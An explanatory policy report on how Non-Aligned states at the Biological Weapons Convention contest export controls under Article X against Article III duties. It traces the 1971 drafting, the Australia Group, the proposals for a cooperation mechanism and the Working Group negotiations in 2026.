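# How Non-Aligned states at the Biological Weapons Convention link controls on AI-era biotechnology to Article X

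## The treaty's promise of peaceful exchange and its ban on transfers

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological and toxin weapons, and requires them to destroy any they hold. It opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, and nearly 190 states have joined. NTI, a Washington think tank that works on weapons of mass destruction, describes it as the first disarmament treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the BWC has no inspectors and no organisation of its own. A small UN office in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit, services its meetings. About every five years, the members hold a Review Conference to assess how the treaty is working and agree on how to interpret it.

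In Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, members promise one another access to biology for peaceful purposes. Many developing countries, often speaking through the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), hold that export controls break that promise. Exporting states reply that Article III, which forbids passing on biological weapons or helping anyone to get them, obliges them to screen what they sell. This decades-old dispute matters for artificial intelligence because governments and companies are now considering similar limits on AI models, biological datasets and gene synthesis.

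### What Articles III and X require

The ban in Article I depends on purpose. States renounce microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, along with equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. A vaccine laboratory may lawfully hold a flask of anthrax bacteria that would be unlawful in a weapons programme. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024) also say in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* that the intended use is what counts, not the item or the amount.

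Article III applies this test to trade. Each party undertakes not to transfer the forbidden items "to any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly", and not to "assist, encourage, or induce" anyone to make or acquire them. The wording on assistance extends the article to ordinary commerce. A fermenter, a steel vessel for growing microbes, is not a weapon, but a firm that sells one to a covert weapons programme has helped that programme, and a government that allowed the sale with little scrutiny has arguably failed in its duty.

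The first paragraph of Article X commits the parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of scientific and technological information, as well as equipment and materials, for peaceful uses of biology, and gives them the right to take part in that exchange. The second paragraph requires states to carry out the whole treaty "in a manner designed to avoid hampering the economic or technological development" of the parties.

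The same fermenter falls under both Article III and Article X. On paper the two articles do not contradict each other, since Article X covers only peaceful exchange and its second paragraph ends "in accordance with the provisions of the Convention", which include Article III. Together, they mean that states should allow peaceful sales and block hostile ones. But if the seller's government doubts the buyer, the treaty has no test for settling the doubt and no body to apply one. The phrase "fullest possible" doesn't help much, because an exporter can take it to mean as full as security allows, while an importer can take it to mean full exchange.

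### The amendment of August 1971

The United Kingdom's *What constitutes assistance and cooperation under Article X?* (2021), a working paper for a BWC meeting, reconstructs the drafting of Article X from conference records and Foreign Office files. The British drafts of 1969 and 1970 contained no similar provision. The neutral and non-aligned delegations in Geneva opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons at the time because they wanted the same treaty to cover chemical weapons, so they offered no amendments on peaceful uses.

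The Soviet Union and its allies proposed the first version of Article X on 30 March 1971, with both paragraphs in nearly their present form. The drafters took its opening phrase from Article IV of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which covers access to civilian nuclear technology. The Soviet ambassador explained that a ban on producing weapons must not harm peaceful biology. On 5 August the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts that kept this text.

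Twelve days later ten neutral and non-aligned states proposed eleven amendments to the two drafts. The sponsors were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Sweden, the United Arab Republic (Egypt) and Yugoslavia. Their last amendment added a sentence to the first paragraph under which parties "shall also co-operate" in the further development and application of biological discoveries for disease prevention or other peaceful ends. This extended the Soviet text from exchange to contributing to other countries' science.

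The United States wanted wording closer to the nuclear treaty. In an internal telegram, the Foreign Office called the sentence "a harmless addition" but suggested limiting the duty to parties "in a position to do so", given the level of science in some likely member states. The final draft of 28 September 1971 included that limit. The American ambassador acknowledged "a significant addition by non-aligned delegations" when presenting the draft.

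The non-aligned states won a duty to contribute, but it applies only to states able to do so, and the text leaves open who decides which states those are. The phrases that matter most for export controls, on the fullest possible exchange and on not hampering development, came from the Soviet Union. The United Kingdom has a stake in the argument and wrote its paper partly to resist a narrow definition of cooperation, but others can check the records behind its account of the dates and drafts.

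CBW Events, analyst Richard Guthrie's reporting service, describes Article X as embodying a bargain tied to the renunciation of biological weapons. That seems to match how many states now see the article, but it slightly overstates the bargain's importance in the original negotiations. The article was added late and met little resistance, and Revill and Garzón Maceda (2022), in *Options for International Cooperation under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention*, note that negotiators gave it limited attention. It became divisive later, over successive Review Conferences.

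### Two understandings that the opposing camps cite

Review Conferences cannot rewrite the treaty, but they adopt declarations, by consensus, on what its articles mean. Both sides of the export dispute find support in the same few lines on Article III in the declaration of the Sixth Review Conference (2006). The United Nations' *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) reproduces the wording.

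Exporting states cite the call for "appropriate measures, including effective national export controls, by all States Parties". These measures are meant to ensure that governments authorise a relevant transfer "only when the intended use is for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty. This makes export control a national task for every member.

Importing states cite a passage two paragraphs later, where the conference reiterated that states should not treat Article III as a reason for "restrictions and/or limitations on transfers" whose purpose the treaty allows. Under Article X, the conference extended this warning to all the provisions of the BWC. It also urged states to review their national rules on transfers and bring them into line with every article, but it did not name anyone to check whether they had done so.

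The Seventh Review Conference repeated both understandings in 2011. In 2022 the members could not agree on a declaration, so the earlier texts still stand.

Together, the two passages describe a policy of controlling exports while allowing legitimate ones. Everyone in the dispute can accept both passages. They disagree about who may judge whether a purpose is legitimate, and whether a government that refuses a sale owes the buyer an explanation or a hearing. The declaration doesn't address either question.

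### The Australia Group and the path to a licence

The best-known attempt to coordinate export controls is the Australia Group, an informal arrangement among exporting states that is not based on a treaty. In 1984, UN investigators found that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran, and it emerged that Iraq had bought some of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Several governments tightened their export rules, but the rules differed, so a buyer refused in one country could try another. Australia proposed that these governments compare their rules, and the group first met in Brussels in June 1985. In the early 1990s, after signs that biological weapons programmes were also using civilian suppliers, the members added pathogens, toxins and laboratory equipment to their controls. More than 40 states and the European Union now take part.

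The group agrees on common control lists but issues no licences. Each member writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. In rough outline, an exporter first checks whether an item is on the list. Fermenters, for example, are listed if they exceed a certain size and have certain containment features. For a listed item, the exporter applies for a licence, and officials consider the buyer, the stated use and the risk that the goods will end up elsewhere. They then approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse it, and a refusal is called a transfer denial.

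A "catch-all" clause also requires exporters to get a licence for an unlisted item if there is reason to think it is meant for a weapons programme. The group's members tell one another about the sales they deny, and a member consults the one that refused before approving essentially the same sale. Members see this as a way to stop a suspect buyer from trying one supplier after another. But it also means that one government's doubts can lead several to turn a buyer away, which is part of why NAM states object to the group as well as to individual refusals.

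National controls of this sort also appear outside the Australia Group. The UN disarmament office's guide to national implementation of the BWC (UNODA, 2023) includes control lists, licensing and a catch-all clause, in a chapter placed under both Article III and Article X.

### Who belongs to the NAM group

States at the BWC form regional groups, which share out the chairs and make joint statements. "Western states" here means the members of the Western Group, which include the United States, Australia, Canada and most EU countries. The largest group is the Group of the Non-Aligned Movement and Other States Parties to the BWC, or NAM group. Its core members belong to the wider Non-Aligned Movement, an association of some 120 mostly developing countries that grew out of the Cold War and includes India, Iran, Pakistan, Cuba, Indonesia and South Africa. The country that chairs the movement has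 lately also spoken for the group in Geneva. Azerbaijan did so in 2022, and Uganda did so after it took over the chair in 2024.

NAM members also make their own statements, and their interests differ. India, for example, joined the Australia Group in 2018, so it helps draw up the export control lists that the NAM group criticises.

China, Brazil and Russia are observers of the Non-Aligned Movement, not members, though commentators often count them as non-aligned. At the BWC, the group's name includes the words "and Other States", so it can also include non-members. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) lists the 137 delegations present but does not sort them by group. Brazil is very likely one of the "other states", because a Brazilian chairs the current talks with one deputy from France and one from Georgia, which looks like the usual split between three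 groups. China's group is harder to establish from the conference papers. Russia traditionally belonged to the Eastern European Group. In 2022 one state left that group and formed a regional group of its own. The Final Document does not name the state, but it was almost certainly Russia. A statement by any of the three countries is therefore not a NAM statement, even when the arguments are similar.

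### From the failed protocol to the Working Group

The last serious attempt to strengthen the BWC ended in 2001. A Special Conference in 1994 had set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to negotiate a legally binding protocol with declarations and inspections. Cooperation under Article X was one of the group's four main subjects and took up a good deal of time. In one session late in the talks, according to a United Nations record, negotiators spent five of 30 meetings on Article X and six and a third on measures to promote compliance.

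The NAM group wanted the protocol to create a Cooperation Committee, which would consult on Article X, monitor what states did under it and review the results. Opponents objected mainly to two proposed powers, prescribing new measures and assessing whether a state was meeting its obligations. Under the second, committee members could have found an exporting country in breach for refusing sales. Some states also wanted a way to adjudicate transfer denials. Negotiators were still far apart on Article III in the summer of 1999. The United Nations' *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999) shows the whole section on strengthening it in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, and the talks stopped. Export controls were only one of many difficulties, and the dispute over them remained unresolved.

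For the next two decades, the members held discussions but negotiated nothing comparable. The Ninth Review Conference, in late 2022, broke this pattern but settled little. Delegates deleted what they could not agree on and deferred the big decisions to a new body, the Working Group on the strengthening of the Convention. In CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), Guthrie called this method "consensus by deletion" combined with "consensus by deferral".

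Its mandate has seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII, which concerns help for a state exposed to danger by a violation of the treaty
- organisation, institutions and money

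The Working Group may recommend legally binding measures. All its proposals must support international cooperation and economic and technological development, "avoiding any negative impacts". That condition applies to all seven topics, so a state that dislikes a proposal on verification, for example, can challenge it on Article X grounds.

The conference also asked for recommendations on two new mechanisms. The cooperation mechanism would help states carry out Article X, and the science advice mechanism would review scientific and technological developments and advise the members on them. The two decisions appear next to each other in the Final Document, in closely matching words. The conference also stated that the new body does not replace the old mandate of the Ad Hoc Group, so that mandate remains available to states that still want the protocol.

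The Working Group decides by consensus, so one objecting state can block the whole report. It received 15 days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, or 60 in all. Littlewood and Lentzos recount that at its first session the group planned ten of these days for compliance and verification and ten for cooperation, including two for the cooperation mechanism. They add that by late 2024 more time had gone to cooperation and to science than to verification.

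The conference had hoped for a result before the end of 2025, but that date passed without one. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the group had used 50 of its meeting days before the August 2026 session and had two weeks of meetings left, one that month and one from 7 to 11 December. The annual Meeting of States Parties, on 14 to 16 December, is due to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, which must take place by the end of 2027 and will receive the group's report. The presidency of that conference goes to the NAM group, which gave up its turn in 2022 on condition that it kept the next one.

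## The Non-Aligned case against export controls

The Non-Aligned Movement has argued against export controls in much the same words for over a decade. The fullest version of the argument is its *BTWC Article X Compliance Mechanism for the Eighth Review Conference* (2016), a working paper that Venezuela submitted for the group on 9 November (BTWC is another abbreviation for the BWC). Azerbaijan restated much of the case in the group's *Statement delivered by the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Azerbaijan* (2022), given on 4 April at a preparatory meeting for the Ninth Review Conference.

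The group holds that Article X gives every party a legal right to use biology for peaceful purposes. It argues that controls agreed among only some parties treat the others unequally, and that the resulting refusals of transfers damage health and development. It concludes that all the parties together should set the rules on transfers, or at least review refusals.

### A duty as binding as the ban

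Under Article X, states "undertake" to facilitate exchange, the same verb that introduces the bans on weapons in Article I and on transfers in Article III. On this reading, a government that blocks a peaceful sale breaks the treaty, just like one that helps a weapons programme, though with far less serious results. The Azerbaijani statement describes cooperation as "an essential part of compliance". It also says that unjustified restrictions on the dual-use goods (those with both peaceful and hostile uses) that countries need to detect and control disease "should be considered a violation of Article X".

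The argument depends heavily on the word "unjustified", which no exporting government would accept as a description of its own restrictions. The 2016 paper goes further and calls for a promise "never under any circumstances" to restrict trade in medicines, vaccines, biological agents or equipment for peaceful purposes. That promise still covers only peaceful trade, and it doesn't settle who judges whether a purpose is peaceful. The legal argument gives the buyer a good claim to an explanation but a weaker claim to the goods.

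### Equal parties and self-appointed judges

The group's objection to who decides is probably its strongest point. According to the Azerbaijani statement, the treaty rests on "equal treatment of all States Parties", and the Review Conference is the "only authority" for reviewing how the treaty operates. Yet a member state that nobody has formally accused of breaking the treaty may be unable to buy equipment that its neighbour buys freely. The government that refuses the sale has in effect judged the buyer untrustworthy, without giving it a chance to see or answer the evidence.

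Neither text names the Australia Group, but the 2016 paper's references to "collective" restrictions and to discriminatory measures, "including those in any international agreements", fit it closely. The NAM group doesn't reject export controls as such. According to the Azerbaijani statement, the best basis for them is guidelines that states negotiate multilaterally and without discrimination. The group objects that a minority of the parties write the control lists that affect the rest, most of them developing countries.

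### Harm to health and development

The Azerbaijani statement says that new techniques make vaccine production "simpler, faster, cheaper and more efficient", and that developing countries in particular could benefit. It also suggests considering price controls and compulsory licensing, under which a government lets others make a patented medicine without the owner's consent. Looser export controls would not address patents or prices, so the group's complaint about access to medicine extends beyond export licences.

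There is also a security argument. In a statement Azerbaijan delivered in November 2021, the Non-Aligned Movement (2021) said that prompt access to new diagnostic equipment helps a country respond to a biological attack as well as to a natural outbreak. In *The BWC Working Group* (2023), a series of daily reports for the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), a civil-society network, Guthrie writes that Ebola and COVID-19 showed that no country is safe from a highly transmissible disease unless countries everywhere can deal with it. If so, an export refusal that weakens one country's laboratories also carries some risk for the exporter.

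The group offers little evidence of how much harm refusals do. Its 2016 paper mentions "denial cases" but gives no total and names no item, buyer or refusing government. Azerbaijan's 2022 statement and a nearly identical one it delivered for the Non-Aligned Movement in 2019 give no cases either. Cuba comes closest to a specific grievance. UNODA lists a Cuban paper of 6 December 2024 whose title describes the US "economic, commercial and financial blockade" as a violation of Article X, but that complaint is about a whole embargo rather than a particular licence.

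Refusals may be more common than the few recorded cases suggest. Australia Group members share their denials in confidence, firms have little reason to publicise a lost sale, and some laboratories presumably never order items they expect to be refused. Without figures, nobody can say how much refusals have harmed public health, or how that harm compares with the effects of shortages of money and trained staff. Equipment alone may not help much. BWPP reports that in August 2023 the Working Group discussed diagnostic laboratories in poor settings whose designs suited richer countries.

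### What the group asks for

The Non-Aligned Movement submitted an action plan for Article X to the Sixth Review Conference in 2006, but BWPP reports that the plan did not win consensus. In *The establishment of a mechanism for the full implementation of Article X* (2009), Cuba proposed, on the group's behalf, a mechanism to carry out the article. Iran also addressed the article's implementation for the group in *Measures for full, effective and non-discriminatory Implementation of the Article X* (August 2013).

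The 2016 paper contains a more detailed design:

- An action plan would identify what countries need, find money and training for them, and deal with obstacles, including denials.
- The Cooperation Committee from the failed protocol talks would return with its monitoring role, and would match offers of help with requests.
- A state that another party refuses could seek redress through a dispute procedure, possibly before a standing body.
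- Every state would periodically review its own rules on transfers and amend them where necessary.

In 2022 the group got part of this. The Ninth Review Conference envisaged a mechanism to "facilitate and support" the implementation of Article X, in a decision quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). This is much weaker than monitoring, and the decision doesn't mention disputes.

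The group also wants cooperation to have the same standing as verification. In its 2022 statement, the group called cooperation its "first priority" and insisted that the treaty "forms a whole". It therefore seeks a legally binding protocol on all the articles, which would tie inspections to promises of exchange. In February 2026 the United States proposed that a future working group on verification concentrate on Articles I and II. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that many delegations resisted. Some wanted verification to extend to Article X, and use the phrase "all provisions of the Convention" to include it.

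The demand for equal standing has a weakness. The group says that only a binding mechanism can assess whether states comply with the treaty, and it does not accept voluntary declarations as a substitute. Yet in its 2016 paper it proposed that a Review Conference set up the Cooperation Committee without waiting for a protocol, to monitor compliance with Article X. Exporting states could fairly ask why their licensing should come under review sooner than other states' laboratories.

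Some requests have disappeared from the joint texts or become less prominent. The 2019 and 2022 statements no longer mention a Cooperation Committee and refer to the review of denials only by pointing to earlier proposals. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by Delegation of the Republic of Uganda* (2025), delivered at the UN General Assembly on 8 October, again called for a binding protocol, the cooperation mechanism and exchange "without restrictions". Its three paragraphs on the BWC do not mention export controls, jointly negotiated guidelines or a procedure for disputes, although elsewhere it objects to undue restrictions on nuclear exports.

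That speech covered the whole of disarmament, so the omission is weak evidence that the group has dropped any of its demands. CBW Events reported in August 2026 that some importing countries still wanted to be able to challenge refused licences. It looks as though the mechanism has become the main joint demand, while individual states press the argument over refusals.

### A fermenter for a vaccine laboratory

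Suppose a public-health institute in a NAM country orders a fermenter to make cholera vaccine. The machine is large enough to be on the Australia Group's list, so the manufacturer applies to its own government for a licence. Officials refuse because the institute shares a site with a military hospital and they can't rule out another use.

The institute has several options today, but all are weak. Its government can vouch for it to the exporting government, which may reconsider but doesn't have to explain its decision. The institute can try a supplier in another Australia Group country, but the first refusal will probably count against it there. A firm outside the group might sell a similar machine, perhaps at a higher price or with poorer servicing. The institute's government can also post a request in the cooperation database that the Seventh Review Conference created in 2011, but the database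 matches offers with requests and has no procedure for complaints. According to CBW Events' *A return to cooperation and assistance under Article X* (2024), several states consider the database underused, and Iran has called it "inefficient".

The treaty offers two formal routes for complaints. Under Article V, parties consult one another about problems in applying the treaty, and any of them can request a formal consultative meeting. Russia did so in 2022 over its allegations against Ukraine and the United States. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*, records that the meeting reached no consensus on an outcome. Article VI allows a state to take an alleged breach to the UN Security Council, where three Australia Group members (the United States, the United Kingdom and France) hold vetoes.

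Under the 2016 proposals, the institute's government would have a right to seek redress through the dispute procedure, where the exporting government would presumably have to give some reason for its refusal. The Cooperation Committee could raise the case in its reviews and look for another state willing to supply the fermenter. The committee would also develop agreed procedures for handling concerns about prohibited activities. In this case, the institute might accept a visit, or report regularly on how it uses the fermenter, in return for a licence.

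But the paper leaves out most of what would decide the case, including who would sit on the standing body, how quickly it would have to act, whether the exporter would have to disclose intelligence, and whether a ruling would be binding. If the body decided by consensus, as BWC meetings normally do, an exporting state with a seat on it could block any finding against itself. The institute would probably get a hearing but might still not get the fermenter.

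### Differences within the group

Cuba and Iran, both under long-standing US sanctions, object most strongly to unilateral coercive measures. Besides its 2024 paper on the embargo, Cuba submitted a paper to the Ninth Review Conference, dated 1 December 2022, that proposed new talks on a binding protocol. UNODA also lists an Iranian paper of 28 November 2022 with proposals for strengthening Article X. Iran submitted three more papers on cooperation and related issues in August 2023, according to CBW Events' *International cooperation and assistance at WG6* (2025). BWPP reports that some delegations have said sanctions are incompatible with Article X, but that more have taken the opposite view.

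Sanctions also raise a different problem from export controls. A licensing decision depends on the item and the buyer, so a laboratory that can document its work has some hope of reversing a denial. An embargo applies to a whole country, and a single laboratory's assurances will not lift it. A procedure for reviewing denials would therefore help a vaccine institute in Nairobi more than it would help one in Havana.

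India's position is harder to place because India belongs to both the NAM group and the Australia Group. India's *Statement delivered by Ms. Subhashini Narayanan, Counsellor (Disarmament)* (2021), from an experts' meeting in August 2021, referred to "equitable benefits" for developing countries and contained no complaint about export controls. Most of it described Indian aid during the pandemic, including almost 66 million vaccine doses for more than 95 countries.

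That November, Ambassador Pankaj Sharma, speaking for India (2021), aligned his country fully with the NAM statement but added that it saw "great value in export control regimes". He supported a Brazilian proposal for a multilateral export control regime, provided it was part of a binding protocol, and cited the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on transfers as a working model. India therefore agrees with the NAM group that all the parties should write the rules together, but it also approves of export controls. It has worked with the other side too. CBW Events notes a joint paper by India and the United States, first submitted in 2016 and updated in 2018, which both countries cited in a debate on Articles III and X.

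This makes India a natural broker. In February 2026 the Working Group's chair asked an Indian diplomat to find wording on how recipients of aid would share its costs, and the meeting then adopted the paragraph. In August, India and Norway led the talks on unilateral coercive measures. The chair also asked Cuba, one of the sharpest critics of sanctions, to work with Australia and the Netherlands toward a compromise text on transfers.

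Southeast Asian states have put more of their effort into building capacity through training, laboratories and funding. In August 2023 the members of ASEAN, the region's intergovernmental association, proposed a Cooperation Advisory Group to facilitate joint projects. The Philippines and Canada have together led the talks on cooperation and written a joint paper. Bangladesh, in South Asia, has similar priorities. In a national statement after the Ninth Review Conference, it asked for a stronger Implementation Support Unit to meet the needs of the least developed countries and did not mention sanctions or export controls.

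African states have also worked on the same practical questions. Malawi co-sponsored a paper on cooperation in 2023 with Georgia, Norway and the Philippines, and in August 2026 South Africa and Canada led the talks on the cooperation fund. For potential recipients, the terms of aid can matter as much as access to goods. CBW Events reports concern that some of them would struggle to pay the share of project costs that donors often ask for as a sign of commitment.

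These differences probably help explain why the joint statements condemn "unjustified" and "undue" restrictions without defining either word. India can sign such a statement and keep its own licensing system, while Cuba can read it as condemning the embargo.

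## The Western reply and the bargaining over transfers

Western states answer the NAM group by citing Article III of the same treaty. They argue that it makes every exporting government responsible for where its goods end up, and so gives that government the right to refuse a sale. They add that these refusals harm few peaceful buyers, and that Western states honour Article X through the aid they give.

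### Responsibility for what leaves the country

Article III bans transfers to terrorist groups as well as to states. In a working paper, the United States calls it critical that the Working Group address non-state actors and describes effective national implementation as essential against bioterrorism. The risk from non-state actors weakens the NAM premise that all parties in good standing deserve the same treatment. A government may intend to comply and still know little about a broker or private laboratory on its territory. An exporter can therefore treat two law-abiding countries differently without accusing either of violating the convention.

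That is a good argument for having controls, but it doesn't show that a minority of governments should write the lists, or that they may refuse a sale without giving a reason. The Review Conferences don't settle the matter either. The October 2025 draft by the chair of the BWC Working Group traces the warning against restricting peaceful transfers, which importing states cite, to the Second Review Conference in 1986, and the call for national export controls only to the Sixth in 2006.

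The argument from sovereignty is harder to answer. If a government is responsible for a bad transfer, it needs the power to stop one. An international body that worked by consensus might never uphold a refusal, because the buyer's allies could block the decision. Licensing officers also often rely on intelligence that they will not share with nearly 190 governments. Most Western states would probably reject any procedure that could overrule them.

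But a government can keep control of the decision and still explain it. In the case of the cholera-vaccine fermenter, officials could tell the institute that the shared military site is the problem and let it propose a remedy. Article V, on consultation, already allows for such talks. According to the October draft, four Review Conferences called the article an appropriate framework for resolving problems in applying the treaty.

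### Whether controls hamper peaceful biology

Western states also say that controls enable trade, because suppliers sell more readily to buyers with proper safeguards. The best evidence on this comes from *BWC Article X* (2025), for which a team led by Shearer spoke to 48 people in 35 interviews between June 2024 and January 2025. Twenty-nine worked on or with BWC delegations, nine came from international organisations and ten were independent experts. The team labelled passages in the transcripts with 67 thematic codes, counted how often each theme came up, and closely analysed the most common themes and some minority views.

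Interviewees broadly supported export controls, regardless of region or national income. Several, including some from the NAM group, said controls help cooperation by reassuring everyone that the importer manages the risks. One thought the Australia Group had in effect set the global standard, so buyers know in advance what suppliers expect. A NAM delegation, however, said a government could easily manipulate controls to block legitimate trade. Others complained that refused buyers seldom learn why. That complaint weakens the Western argument, because a known standard helps buyers only if they can find out where they fell short.

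The sample has a serious gap because the team could not interview several of the states that care most about export controls and sanctions, and used their past statements instead. The team invited 170 individuals and offices, but most invitations to delegations went unanswered and 13 delegations declined. The researchers suspect that some delegations did not want to talk to an American organisation. "Broad support" therefore describes a group that lacked some of the main critics. The interviews still suggest that some NAM diplomats are more comfortable with export controls in private than the joint statements imply.

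*BWC Article X* cites a British paper from 2023 and an American one from 2024, in which both governments report that they deny few transfers and that only a small share of their exports needs a licence. This evidence is relevant, and the NAM group has published nothing comparable. But an exporter's overall refusal rate can be low even when it refuses a few buyers often. An exporter that refuses ten of 1,000 applications has a refusal rate of 1 percent, but if four of those ten were among only five applications from one country, that country has lost 80 percent of its orders.

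Licensing figures also exclude sales for which no one seeks a licence. Interviewees said that some firms avoid sanctioned countries even where medical goods are exempt, because the paperwork is burdensome or they fear trouble with a government whose market matters more to them. One independent expert described significant barriers to getting supplies for medical research, including vaccine development. Several donor delegations called such claims exaggerated. Shearer's team concluded that blocked transfers appear to be the exception, but accepted that they may be a substantial share of what a poorer country or a single institution tries to import.

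That conclusion seems reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. To measure the harm, researchers would need figures on refusals by destination, item and stated use, data on waiting times, and a survey of laboratories that gave up before applying. Even then they could not say how many refusals were mistaken, because the statistics would not show whether a refusal had stopped a weapons programme or a vaccine, and the exporter may never find out.

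### Aid as compliance with Article X

According to UNODA, the United States submitted its report on implementing Article X on 5 December 2024, one day before Cuba submitted its paper on the embargo. The two countries do not address each other's arguments, with the United States offering its report as evidence of compliance and Cuba responding with a complaint about trade.

Since 2011, Review Conferences have encouraged all members to report on Article X every two years, but few do. UNODA's *National Article X reports* lists three for 2024, from the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, and none for the previous three years. Shearer's team counted 39 reports in all, from 12 states, the European Union and a partnership of donor countries. The 12 states include Cuba, India and Iraq, so reporting isn't purely a Western practice. Those who submit reports choose what to include, and many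 interviewees said they rarely or never read them.

The aid answers part of the NAM case by meeting the duty, which the non-aligned states added in 1971, to help develop biology for peaceful ends. It does less to fulfil the promise of the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, because training does not replace a machine that a government refused to license. Donors also tend to fund their own priorities. Shearer's team found 76 requests and 30 offers in the treaty's cooperation database. The requests tended to focus on building capacity and acquiring technology, while the offers tended to focus on non-proliferation and national legislation.

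Some versions of the NAM demand go too far in the other direction. If every unmet request put donors in breach of Article X, every donor would be permanently in breach, since no budget could cover the world's need for laboratories (Shearer et al.). This is a strong reason to judge aid separately from trade restrictions.

### The cooperation mechanism

The proposed cooperation mechanism deals mainly with aid. India has called it the "core" of efforts to strengthen cooperation under the treaty, in a statement published by its Permanent Mission of India. In the October 2025 draft it has three main parts:

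- A steering group of 20 states, chosen by the Review Conference with regard to regional balance, would assess project proposals and recommend which to fund.
- An advisory group open to every member would approve the recommended projects as a single package. It could also discuss wider problems with Article X, including "opportunities and obstacles" to cooperation.
- A voluntary fund would pay for the projects. The Review Conference would set a target, and its president would hold a pledging conference.

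A government wanting a better diagnostic laboratory would submit a proposal with aims, costs and a timetable. The steering group would check that nobody else was already paying for the same thing, and members would stay out of discussions of their own projects. The October draft encouraged the poorest countries and small island states to cover 5 percent of the cost and others 10 percent, partly in kind if they wished. Once the advisory group had approved the package, the fund would pay, and the government would report on the results.

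Every project would have to be consistent with Article III as well as Article X. The draft does not exempt funded equipment from export licensing, so the vaccine institute might win a grant for its fermenter and still be refused a licence for it. The mechanism has no power to rule on that refusal. Its advisory group could discuss it, which is why delegations later fought so hard over the wording of the group's mandate.

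Decision-making is another weak point. The annual Meeting of States Parties would serve as the advisory group, sitting for up to a day. Some states want that meeting to have decision-making powers between Review Conferences, while others would reserve decisions for the Review Conference, held every five years. The draft is also inconsistent about whether the steering group must work by consensus or only "make every effort" to do so. Under strict consensus, any one of the group's 20 members could block a project for political reasons.

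### Who may pay, and what paying buys

The October draft offered large donors to the voluntary fund the right to observe the steering group's meetings, speak and submit papers. States outside the group, UN agencies and intergovernmental organisations would have to give at least 10 percent of the fund's target to qualify. Foundations, universities, charities and companies would have to give 20 percent.

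CBW Events reports that in February 2026 some delegations worried that observer status gave funders too much influence, while others feared that donors would stay away without it. Both worries have some basis. Observers have no vote, but a steering group that depends on a few large donors will listen to them. Russia objected because it opposes letting observers address BWC meetings at all.

Western states disagreed over whether to accept money from sources other than member states. In August the Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute unless the European Union, which is not a party to the treaty, could also do so. The United States refused to remove the brackets around text allowing such contributions. Everyone else who spoke in that debate favoured a wider pool of donors, and CBW Events found the American reasons unclear.

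India reminded the meeting that the fund had started as a plan for assessed contributions, which members must pay, and had become voluntary in the search for consensus. Importing states had therefore already given up guaranteed money and now faced limits on voluntary money. India suggested that donors from outside the membership might sit in the advisory group, which would keep the steering group small. On 21 August South Africa reported that the talks had produced no consensus on the fund or on donors' place in the steering group.

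### The transfer text in August 2026

Delegates were just starting page 21 of a 29-page draft when the Working Group's seventh session closed in December 2025, according to CBW Events (2025). By August 2026, the chair had secured provisional agreement on most of the text, and restrictions on transfers were among the hardest points left.

He gave India and Norway a paragraph that one delegation had proposed and others had barely discussed. After three consultations on 18 and 19 August, they had largely rewritten it, borrowing from Review Conference declarations and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their package contained general language on transfers and a list of tasks for the advisory group. The United Nations (2026) has posted transcripts of the debates that followed, but these were produced by speech-recognition software and are not official records, so they are more reliable for the delegations'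 positions than for exact wording.

On 21 August the meeting provisionally agreed the opening paragraph on "restrictions and/or limitations" on transfers. According to CBW Events, agreement was possible because the facilitators had reworded the paragraph to recall what earlier Review Conferences had said. Delegates also accepted the first sub-paragraph, which urges members to carry out the treaty without hampering development or peaceful cooperation. Cuba had insisted on the words "peaceful purposes", as in Article X, instead of purposes the treaty does not prohibit. The chair objected that people might disagree about what is peaceful, but gave way when nobody opposed the change. Delegates probably accepted these passages because they restate existing commitments.

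The other sub-paragraph calls on states to keep their national rules on transfers consistent with the treaty. Russia proposed the phrase "consistent with the Convention", and the United States supported it. China then asked for a specific reference to Article X. Iran agreed and wanted the text to mention export control regimes too. India proposed a compromise that referred to the whole treaty, "including" Article X.

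According to the United Nations transcript of the next day's debate, the United States replied that naming Article X without Articles III or VII would unbalance the text. France, Germany and Japan also preferred the general wording. Iran, Cuba and Belarus answered that the passage was in a section on cooperation, so Article X was the natural article to name. India pointed out that everyone in the small consultations, including those now objecting, had said they could accept the reference. Uganda, apparently speaking for itself rather than for the NAM group, had argued for the broad version the day before, because transfers also matter for emergency help under Article VII.

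The reference to Article X would change very little legally because, as France observed, a rule can hardly be consistent with the whole treaty and inconsistent with one of its articles. It might matter more politically, since an importing state could quote it whenever it lost a licence. Naming export controls would go further by subjecting the Australia Group's work to the same test of consistency. South Korea's position fits this reading, as it was willing to consider the reference to Article X but opposed the one to export controls.

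The United States also proposed a sentence on the importance of national transfer controls for preventing proliferation and promoting international security. Belarus asked who would decide which measures served those aims. India later said that delegates were discussing whether to move the sentence to the section on national implementation, where it would no longer be next to the passage on restrictions.

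Delegates disagreed over the wording of the advisory group's tasks. Australia wanted to replace "obstacles" with "challenges", while Cuba, Iran and Belarus wanted to keep "obstacles", if necessary alongside "challenges". India noted that delegates had already agreed to "opportunities and obstacles" elsewhere in the draft. The word "obstacles" suggests that somebody put them there, and Cuba and Iran have the United States in mind, whereas "challenges" could equally refer to problems such as a shortage of technicians.

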